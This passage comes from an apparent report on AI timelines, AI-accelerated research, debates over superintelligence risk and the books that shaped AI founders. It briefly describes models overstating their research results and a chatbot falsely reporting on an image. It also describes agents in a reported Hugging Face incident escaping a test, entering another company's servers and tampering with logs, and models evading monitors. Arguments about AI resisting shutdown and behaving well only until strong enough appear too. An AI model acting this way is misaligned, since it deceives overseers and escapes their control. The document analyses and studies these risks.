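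Whether to credit the speed-up to AI or to extra chips is partly a question of accounting. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still the indirect cause. But the distinction matters for the future, because a speed-up that needs ever more chips will be limited by money and factory capacity, whereas better AI labour can be copied cheaply. Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's actual purchases and infers the extra chips from what a sensible company would do.

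He also tests the large speed-ups that staff report. In Greenblatt's model, making researchers seven times faster is worth about as much as having eleven times the computing power for experiments. Anthropic should then prefer losing 91 percent of that computing power, or 98 percent of its researchers, to giving up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only 1.3 times, and about 10 to 12 percent faster progress overall.

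The comparison is with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the answers exclude whatever help researchers got from it, and they come from another company. Even so, 12 is far higher than 1.3, and people probably think harder about what they would give up than about which emoji to click. Tadepalli adds that someone who claims to be 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim the equivalent, 1,100 percent more productive.

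The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration that doesn't involve AI speeding up its own development. A late comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, recalls a similar acceleration that year in the index on which Anthropic based its own measure. The leading models' scores began to rise about twice as fast when developers started training models to reason at length. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models did not start rising faster until late 2025, and then they sped up by about the same factor. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same improvement in training, made later.

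Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fits this account. It found strong evidence that three of four measures of ability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models. METR accepts that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI is now sustaining the faster pace. Its reasons are redacted, so nostalgebraist's explanation is the hardest for an outsider to dismiss.

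Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason to doubt that AI assistance now determines which companies make progress. If it did, the company with the best internal models should pull away from the rest. Tadepalli notes that Google's new models have instead caught up, even though its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Google's enormous supply of chips may have helped, which would again suggest that labour is only part of the explanation.

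### Research that AI cannot yet do alone

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do research with little human help. In October, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but neither fully solved the problem and both had prior knowledge of the method.

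Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions from human studies that were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had done the human studies then judged the agents' results and rejected both.

The sample is small, covering one training method and two research questions, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. The failures are also compatible with METR's finding, because an assistant that cannot choose a good question can still save an expert weeks of programming. But they do count against the idea that AI is nearly ready to replace the expert, because a replacement would have to supply good ideas and recognise bad results, and these agents did neither reliably.

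Nathan Lambert expects this division of labour to last. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run thousands of chips together. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but doesn't think it will make the models "dramatically different in nature". He suggests that people inside the companies expect AI to surpass them soon because they see how quickly it is taking over the engineering.

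Tadepalli's most basic objection applies even if AI takes over all of AI research. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as one more research milestone. Many people with long timelines dispute this step because, like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think AI would have to learn other fields from experience outside the laboratory. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds the need for outside experience a plausible bottleneck but has not decided whether it is decisive. The futurists can answer that a superhuman researcher would look for ways to learn from less data, as people do, though nobody yet knows whether it would find them.

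### What would settle the question

If Anthropic's speed-up came from a single improvement in training, its scores should keep rising at about twice the old rate in 2027, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the pace should rise again, to three or four times the old rate by the end of 2027, and at more than one company. A rise from 2 to 2.5 times would be weak evidence of this, because METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

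To separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips, METR would also need permission to publish how much computing power each company uses for experiments. If progress keeps accelerating while that figure stays on its old trend, Tadepalli's explanation is wrong. AI's direct contribution is smaller than METR thinks if both accelerate together.

A better test of how much AI helps could be based on METR's randomised pilot. It would need projects that last weeks, several kinds of research, and a group that uses the same older model every year. A growing gap between that group and people using the newest models would show that the help is increasing. Epoch AI could also repeat its test with methods that humans discovered after the models' training ended. A model that regularly achieved most of the gain from those methods would be supplying ideas as well as labour.

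Even if AI succeeded at long research projects, the effect on AI progress would be uncertain. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20.5 percent chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The median superforecaster gave 18 percent. Both groups made their forecasts before the events of 2026 and might well give higher figures now, but they evidently thought other bottlenecks would remain.

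None of these measurements would show whether automated AI research leads to general superintelligence. Evidence on that would come from AI's progress at work that no computer can mark, such as diagnosing unusual illnesses, running a business or designing tests that METR's staff would use. If AI were doing most AI research by the end of 2028 but had improved little at such work, the sceptics would be right about the missing step. If it improved at both together, the AI Futures Project's assumption would look sound, even if its predicted dates had been too early.

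## Whether superintelligence would be dangerous

People who agree about when superintelligence will arrive can disagree about whether it will be safe. Ray Kurzweil expects it early and welcomes it because he thinks people will merge with their machines and so have no rival species to fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it will kill everyone, yet he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say little about dates in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, told the debate moderator Rudyard Griffiths in 2023 that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because people have had decades to deal with climate change and have done little.

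### Goals and the means to them

Nick Bostrom set out the standard argument for danger in *Superintelligence*. It starts from what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and this skill doesn't determine what the goal is. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have making more paperclips as its only final goal.

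Bostrom adds that machines with very different goals would have reason to take some of the same steps, which he calls instrumental convergence. Whether a machine's goal is to make paperclips, cure cancer or prove a theorem, it is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, stops anyone from changing its goal, and acquires money, computers and raw materials. People could switch it off, and they use land and energy that it could use, so it would have a reason to overcome them if it could, even without hating them. It would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it was safe.

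The orthogonality thesis is hard to deny, but it is about which minds are possible, and developers don't pick a mind at random. A reader commenting on von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) argues that someone can accept the thesis and still think developers will find it fairly easy to give AI decent goals. Instrumental convergence also depends on how much a goal demands. A machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel, but one with the goal of booking a flight by five o'clock for under £300 has little use for vast resources.

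### Russell's off switch

Stuart Russell argues that the danger comes from how engineers design AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he describes a "standard model" in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective as well as it can. People rarely manage to state everything they care about. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat because his food did too. Russell argues that a more capable machine will do more damage with whatever people leave out. Because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as he puts it, the machine will also resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.

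He would instead build machines that try to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those are, and learn about them from what people do. In his example, a robot could book a hotel for its owner. As far as it knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, so booking at once is worth +10 on average. If it checks with her first, she will switch it off in the 40 percent of cases where she would dislike the hotel, making those cases worth 0. The other 60 percent are worth 30 on average, so checking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The robot therefore prefers to let her decide whether to switch it off.

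That preference comes entirely from the robot's doubt. If it were certain that the booking was worth +10, it would gain nothing by checking, and if it also thought she sometimes pressed the switch by mistake, it would do better to disable the switch. Nobody has shown how to keep a very capable learner unsure in the right way. Developers train today's language models on people's judgments, which is part of Russell's idea. But they turn those judgments into a score and train the model to raise it, which brings back the fixed objective.

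### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers could not give a superintelligence the right goal even if they knew exactly what to ask for. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until its output scores well, and nobody can read off from the numbers what it will do. In the book's phrase, AI is "grown, not crafted".
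2. A system trained to succeed at difficult tasks comes to act as if it wants things, as a chess program acts as if it wants to win.
3. What it wants may match the developers' aims only under the conditions of training. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and the result was a species that craves ice cream.
4. A superintelligence with strange wants would have little use for people and would defeat them in any conflict.

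Training may not remove unwanted goals, because it can remove only what affects behaviour. A system that wants something else, but helps because helping raises its score, will score as well as one that wants to help. In *Resources for Chapter 4*, the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the opposite view, that training would surely remove such goals, as an objection to the third step.

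Evolution may be a poor comparison, though. Kraus points out that no engineer watched over it, paused it to run tests or changed its course. Paul Christiano suggests animal breeding as a closer parallel. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite probably be friendly, though the method might fail for minds far more capable than any the breeders had seen. These objections make the third step much less certain but don't refute it.

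Kraus's main reason for hope is that AI could help with the research needed to make its successors safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI clever enough to have useful ideas and well-behaved enough not to kill anyone.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom but complain that it offers stories instead of evidence. The longest of these stories follows Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus observes that the story depends on careless developers, badly protected laboratories and a public that never suspects AI.

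He thinks three questions remain open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a hostile AI would win, and what people will do before one exists. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. To be that sure of a conclusion that depends on three steps, a person has to be about 99.8 percent sure of each, and analogies with ice cream cannot justify such confidence. But someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance should still expect a 12.5 percent chance of disaster.

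### Could a superintelligence miss the point?

In a 2019 *New York Times* article about Russell's book, Melanie Mitchell questioned whether a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to understand what its makers meant. Steven Pinker made a similar objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), mocking the idea that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would be so stupid as to wreck the world through a misunderstanding.

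This objection has held up well against the literal-minded machines of the early thought experiments. Language models learn from human writing and are good at working out what a vague request means. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on the machine misunderstanding people. Another of von Wendt's readers replies that a superintelligence would understand people's goals but not care about them, much as a confidence trickster understands what his victims want. Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be separated from values so cleanly. She may be right about machines that learn from human writing, but confidence tricksters also learned from other people and still do not care about their victims' goals.

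### No drive to dominate

Pinker also accuses the pessimists of confusing thinking with wanting. He argues that evolution made people competitive, so they assume a clever machine would compete with them, but its goals come from whoever builds it. LeCun agrees. He told Griffiths that people seek dominance because they are a social species with a hierarchy, while orangutans "don't have any desire to dominate anybody". He also called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in an interview covered by Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

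This argument is a good answer to anyone who infers hostility from intelligence alone, but Bostrom doesn't make that inference. Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so the two disagree mainly about how well people will choose the goals. The danger also doesn't depend on machines wanting power. Bengio explained to Griffiths that survival is a useful step towards almost any goal, so a machine might protect itself merely to finish what people had asked it to do.

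LeCun's better argument is that making AI safe is an ordinary engineering problem. Nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, before they existed, but passengers now trust them with their lives. He expects developers to begin with machines much less intelligent than people, test them in closed conditions and improve them step by step. He says developers will not build machines they cannot make safe.

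Engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to study it. Kraus sees no strong reason to expect AI to go directly from being too weak to kill everyone to being too strong to stop. A slower takeoff would give engineers more chances to learn from small failures.

LeCun's promise that nobody will build unsafe machines is harder to accept because he also told Griffiths that language models like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe". He did not think they could reach human-level intelligence, and he bet that better designs would replace them within five years, by mid-2028. In late 2026 the leading companies still build on language models, and many of their employees think these models may soon automate AI research. LeCun's confidence rested on his own safer design, which he acknowledged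 nobody had built, so it gives no reason to think that the systems companies are actually making are safe. He also expects good people's AI to defeat bad people's AI, which assumes that someone knows how to make an AI that is good.

### Machines that people trust too far

Toby Walsh and Mitchell worry more about unreliable machines than superintelligent ones. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Narayanan and Mitchell discuss an early version of ChatGPT that could not draw a room without an elephant in it. The chatbot told Mitchell that the picture contained no elephant, but it had used a separate image generator and had no access to the result. Software that reports its work as correct without checking it could do great harm in a hospital or an army, however intelligent it is.

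Walsh and Mitchell fear that people will hand over decisions to machines that make them badly. Better engineering should reduce this danger, whereas the one Bostrom describes grows as AI becomes more capable. Evidence for one danger is not evidence against the other, and both lead to some of the same advice. Max Tegmark told Griffiths that companies and armies that keep people in charge may lose to rivals that let AI decide, until nobody needs people for anything. He fears that people will hand over decisions because machines make them well. His fear, like Walsh and Mitchell's, is a reason to keep people in control of important decisions.

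Mitchell thinks Tegmark's scenario is unlikely, partly because in 2023 she saw no sign that AI would become capable and independent enough to replace people across the workforce. That reason has weakened as AI has improved. She also thinks society is resilient because its many institutions and technologies protect it from sudden shocks. This is a better reason to doubt that a single disaster would kill everyone than to doubt that people could gradually lose control to AI.

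### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark debated Mitchell and LeCun in Toronto on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Mitchell had argued against Russell on a similar motion in a 2021 podcast, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

Before the debate, Tegmark described three routes to extinction: an AI with the wrong goal, a person who uses AI to kill, and economic competition that leaves people powerless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the dangers similarly, into misalignment, misuse and systemic risks. Mitchell considered only misuse plausible, and did not think it could threaten humanity's existence. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the overall risk above 10 percent, while LeCun compared it to the risk from an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100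 million.

LeCun and his opponents were partly answering different questions. LeCun said there was no threat because engineers would make AI safe, while Bengio and Tegmark said engineers would do so only if they took the threat seriously. Both could be right if engineers make AI safe because they worry about the danger.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they were willing to change their minds. In the final vote, 64 percent supported it and 36 percent opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this three-point swing as a win for Mitchell and LeCun. But the voting system failed that night, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. If 500 people replied, the margin of error would be about four points even if they were a random sample. Munk Debates (2023) also says that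 only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but larger numbers may have switched in both directions and cancelled out.

### Eight weeks of argument

A much longer debate produced almost as little agreement. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. It published the results in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Both groups read, debated and made forecasts over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

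They had to estimate the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
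| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the worried group's move from 25 to 20 percent had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice the danger after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

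The groups also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow a typical gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The economic effects of AI, though widely debated, were not a strong crux.

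Both groups thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, but the sceptics' estimates were low because they thought the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be difficult even for advanced AI. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. It gave more weight to arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

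The study, later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), was small, and its participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how most experts would respond to such arguments. The gap between the participants' risk estimates matters less for policy than its size suggests, because several sceptics considered even a 1 percent risk alarmingly high. One thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance that most of humanity would die as to a 25 percent chance.

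### The warnings of September 2026

Whether their peers would change their minds was one crux that was informative for both groups. Researchers at the leading companies gave the public some evidence about this in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month after three years of working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he insists that his colleagues' fear of extinction is "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives tone it down for the press. His account contradicts the critics who think executives exaggerate the danger to sell their products.

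Others soon joined him. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that days earlier, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had described AI as entering a frightening phase. Constantin (2026) writes in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning.

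The most informative statement came from Christiano, whose comparison with breeding had made him more hopeful than Yudkowsky. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Statements like these are good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence of the size of the risk, because nobody can check judgments like Nanda's 10 percent or the sceptics' 0.12 percent against past cases.

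### What AI agents have done

The sceptics in the 2023 study had asked for demonstrations, and Mitchell had good reason to want careful ones. She told Griffiths about a report that GPT-4 had hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and had lied to the worker. When she looked into it, she found that GPT-4 had no access to the web and that a human had guided it with prompts and typed everything in.

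The security incident at Hugging Face is a more serious demonstration. In Sinha's account, the agents escaped from a test, entered another company's servers and tampered with the logs. People who fear superintelligence can rightly see instrumental convergence in this, because access and secrecy are useful for almost any task, and an agent might seek them without wanting power for its own sake. Those who share Walsh's and Mitchell's worries can also rightly see unreliable software that people had failed to contain. The incident is much weaker evidence of strange goals, since agents that wanted only to finish an assigned task might have done the same.

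Kraus suggests having cheap AI models watch more powerful ones as one safeguard. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, the test measures their ability to escape undetected, not whether they would try without being told to.

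## How popular books have shaped what people expect

Before the 2020s, no AI agent was known to have broken into another company's servers, so people who feared or longed for superintelligence had mostly got the idea from books and films. A few of these people founded AI companies or paid for research. Others wrote about AI in the press or made policy on it, but most did none of these things. The evidence that books shaped people's expectations is good for some founders, fair for journalists and officials, and very weak for the general public.

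### What the founders read

The clearest case is Shane Legg, who read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as a young software engineer. He told TIME in 2023 that the book led him to estimate a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003, for which he wrote a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence", and in 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. By 2023 about 600 people, a quarter of DeepMind's staff, had joined a group he started for colleagues interested in AGI.

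Legg's date is only a year from Kurzweil's 2029, which fits his account. But Legg told the story more than twenty years later, and he had also worked for Ben Goertzel, who already believed in AGI, so the book was probably not his only influence.

One of Kurzweil's later books, *How to Create a Mind*, led to a job at Google. In 2012 he showed a draft to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and asked him to invest in a new company, but Page hired him instead.

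Hassabis took more from fiction. In a June talk at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that as a teenager he had probably read too much science fiction, along with *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book about minds and mathematics. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in March 2026. A LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby's remark that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis identifies with Ender Wiggin, the gifted boy in the novel *Ender's Game* who trains on a space station to command a war against aliens.

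Hassabis used to imagine gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded research centre to build a safe superintelligence. Mallaby describes this as a mixture of the Manhattan Project and the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*. If Mallaby is right, the novel helped shape DeepMind's early ideas about safety.

### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Within weeks, Elon Musk tweeted that it was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended the book the following year, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller, which is rare for a dense work of philosophy.

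Research funding soon followed. In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, co-founded by Max Tegmark, for research on keeping AI beneficial. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, including one led by Bostrom.

Musk was worried about AI before Bostrom's book came out. He had already invested in DeepMind, and in early 2014 he tried to buy the company, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. The investor Peter Thiel had put money into DeepMind in 2010, partly because so few people believed in its aims. Bostrom probably did more to make the fear of AI respectable than to create it. Donors who were privately anxious about AI could now point to an Oxford professor's book, and researchers who took their money had less need to justify it to colleagues.

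Sam Altman's case is better documented, because he wrote about the book at the time. In a blog post of February 2015 he called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In May he told Musk by email that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI that December.

Mallaby tells the story from DeepMind's side. Google had bought the company in 2014 for $650 million, and Musk resented losing it. He and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, later heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board and then helped start a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. Mallaby blames OpenAI's founding for ending the hope that a single careful team would build AGI.

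So a book that warned against racing to build superintelligence helped persuade at least one reader to join the race. Altman has since given similar credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. In 2023 he posted that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been partly teasing, but a reader who becomes convinced that superintelligence is coming, and that everything depends on who controls it, has a reason to build it first.

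Someone could also accept Bostrom's arguments without acting on them. Mallaby recounts an exchange in which Geoffrey Hinton said he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked why he was still doing the research. "The prospect of discovery is too sweet," Hinton replied. He left Google years later, after ChatGPT appeared.

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) reached a wider audience. It opens with a story about a secret team whose AI makes a fortune online and gradually takes over the world. It also describes an argument at a party in which Page accused Musk of being "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Journalists have since retold that quarrel as one reason OpenAI was founded. Musk endorsed the book, and Barack Obama included it on his 2018 reading list.

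Funders in the effective altruism movement have their own reason to care who reads such books. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao explains the arithmetic behind the movement's slogan "earn to give". Suppose a graduate could either work at a charity or get rich and pay for two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective. Getting rich would then do 20 times as much good. If half of what the graduate would have achieved at the charity would have happened anyway, the advantage doubles to 40 times. Hao calls the numbers arbitrary, but people who reason this way will value one convinced billionaire above a hundred thousand ordinary readers. An author who wants to influence research funding could reasonably do the same.

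### How far to trust the founding stories

Two books published in 2026 supply much of what is publicly known about these events. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis for his book, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose drew on more than 150 interviews and unpublished company documents for his, according to the publisher's description in NetGalley's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026). Roose covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including the disagreements that led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI.

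The drawback of this kind of access is that a founder would rather tell a biographer he was moved by a great book or by fear for humanity than say he wanted money or disliked a rival. Altman's blog post and email are more reliable than anyone's later memories, because he wrote them before he knew how events would turn out.

Reviewers have also complained that Mallaby accepts too much. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, objects to the book's many references to God and to its first-page claim that AI signals the deepest change since people became capable of abstract thought some 70,000 years ago. The LessWrong reviewer calls the book very good but dislikes the same sentence, because abstract thought probably emerged gradually and much earlier.

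### A vocabulary for journalists and officials

The website Edge used to ask scientists and writers one question a year. In 2015 it was "What do you think about machines that think?" The introduction attributed the word "superintelligence" to Bostrom and cited Stephen Hawking's recent warning that full AI could end the human race. Nearly 200 people answered, and their essays filled a 541-page book. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* selects 32 of the essays, written by computer scientists and software engineers.

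Many AI experts rejected the worry about superintelligence. Rodney Brooks wrote that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded". Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell, doubted that a mind as clever as a person but a thousand times faster, which Bostrom had imagined, would find a solution to the problems of the Middle East. Norvig had spent an hour thinking about them without finding one himself.

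Thomas Dietterich, another computer scientist, took the idea more seriously. He divided an intelligence explosion into four steps: a machine runs experiments, finds simplifying patterns, designs better machines, and gives those machines independence and resources. He thought only the last step was dangerous, and that engineers could prevent it by limiting what an automated designer can give to new machines. DeepMind's three founders blamed Hollywood for the doomsday images in the press. They quoted Norvig's joke that people had stopped lamenting AI's failure and begun to lament its success.

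The political scientist Bernard Cohen observed in 1963 that the press is much better at telling people what to think about than what to think. Bostrom seems to have influenced the Edge contributors in a similar way, since even those who thought he was wrong were answering his question. But Hawking, who was far better known, had also helped draw attention to that question.

Officials also learned about the subject through reviews. In about 2016 a US Air Force journal published Berke's essay *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which discussed Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013). Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, became interested in AI when he interviewed Kurzweil, an optimist, in 2000, and later wrote one of the gloomiest books on the subject. Berke credits Bostrom with a vocabulary that lets both sides address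 the same questions, but also concludes that nobody needs a doomsday scenario to see how hard it is to make software safe.

*The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough's chapter in a 2025 book, begins with the closure of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford on 16 April 2024, when the risks it had studied were already in the news.

### The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote their 2025 book to influence policy. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concentrated on technical research until about 2022, then turned to warning people about AI. According to MIRI (2025), producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. This counts against the view that authors predict doom for money, although a book can also attract donors.

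The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic nonfiction, and eighth in hardcover. Its supporters, who had little else in common, included the actress Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and a retired three-star general.

The launch also shows how a book can reach people who never read it. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) lists a profile of Yudkowsky by Roose in the *New York Times*, an interview on Roose's podcast, an appearance by Soares on Bannon's show and a long extract in *The Atlantic*. Three days after publication, *The Atlantic* also ran a review by Adam Becker, who called the book rambling and shallow. He described its authors as earnest and "not grifters", but "just wrong".

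Other reviewers were just as divided. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, while Tom Whipple, the science editor of *The Times* of London, found its claims credible but hoped they were wrong. Gary Marcus thought the situation was worrying, but much less so than the authors suggested. Steven Levy wrote in *Wired* that the book's scenarios seemed too bizarre to be true, though he couldn't be sure.

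Some of the most disappointed readers already took the danger seriously. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a forum for effective altruists, the reviewer had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods are likely to fail. Clara Collier found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. These readers wanted a better argument for the danger, but the authors were trying to reach people who had never heard one. Scott Alexander recalls in his *Book Review* that when he was giving out grants, he asked MIRI what it could offer that its better-connected rivals could not, and was told "moral clarity".

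The book also reached the US Congress. Representative Brad Sherman held it up at a hearing in January 2026, recommended it and remarked that the title said it all. But Sherman had already warned about superhuman AI in a speech in 2007, so his concern did not originate with the book. MIRI, which is not a neutral source, reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, and that a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited MIRI's chief executive to testify. MIRI acknowledges that it is too early to judge the book's effect.

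Good publicity did not bring in as much money as MIRI had hoped. In December 2025 it launched its first fundraising appeal in six years, with a target of $6 million. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured the full $1.6 million match promised by another fund, but still fell well short. The earlier funding boom had depended on a few very rich readers, and making the bestseller list did not replace their donations.

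### Sceptical books and their readers

Sceptics' books have also found readers, but the two camps' readerships are hard to compare. Publishers rarely release sales figures, and a bestseller list shows only how a book did against others in the same week. When *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* announced the ranking of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on LessWrong, one reader asked what the ranking meant, given how few Amazon reviews the book had. Another replied that bookshops consider the list when deciding what to stock. A high ranking can therefore lead to further sales.

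Hao's *Empire of AI* is the most successful of the critical books. It was a bestseller in 2025 and then won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction, as Roell notes in *The Best AI Books in 2026*. Much of its appeal comes from its reporting on OpenAI and its workers, all of which a reader could accept without doubting that AGI is possible. *The AI Con*, published the same month, attacks the idea of AGI directly. Marche reviewed it together with Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

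The more technical sceptics were unlucky with their timing. Melanie Mitchell's guide came out in 2019 and Erik Larson's attack on the "myth" of AI in 2021, before most people had talked to a chatbot. By the time ChatGPT created a mass audience for books on AI, some of the sceptics' best examples of what machines could not do were out of date.

Many people who buy a book about AI may not want to hear from either camp. Roell, who edits the site Five Books, asked ChatGPT for the year's best books on AI, and its list included Hao's book and the one by Yudkowsky and Soares. When asked for just one, it recommended Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, a practical guide to working with AI.

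### Thirty years of stories in the press

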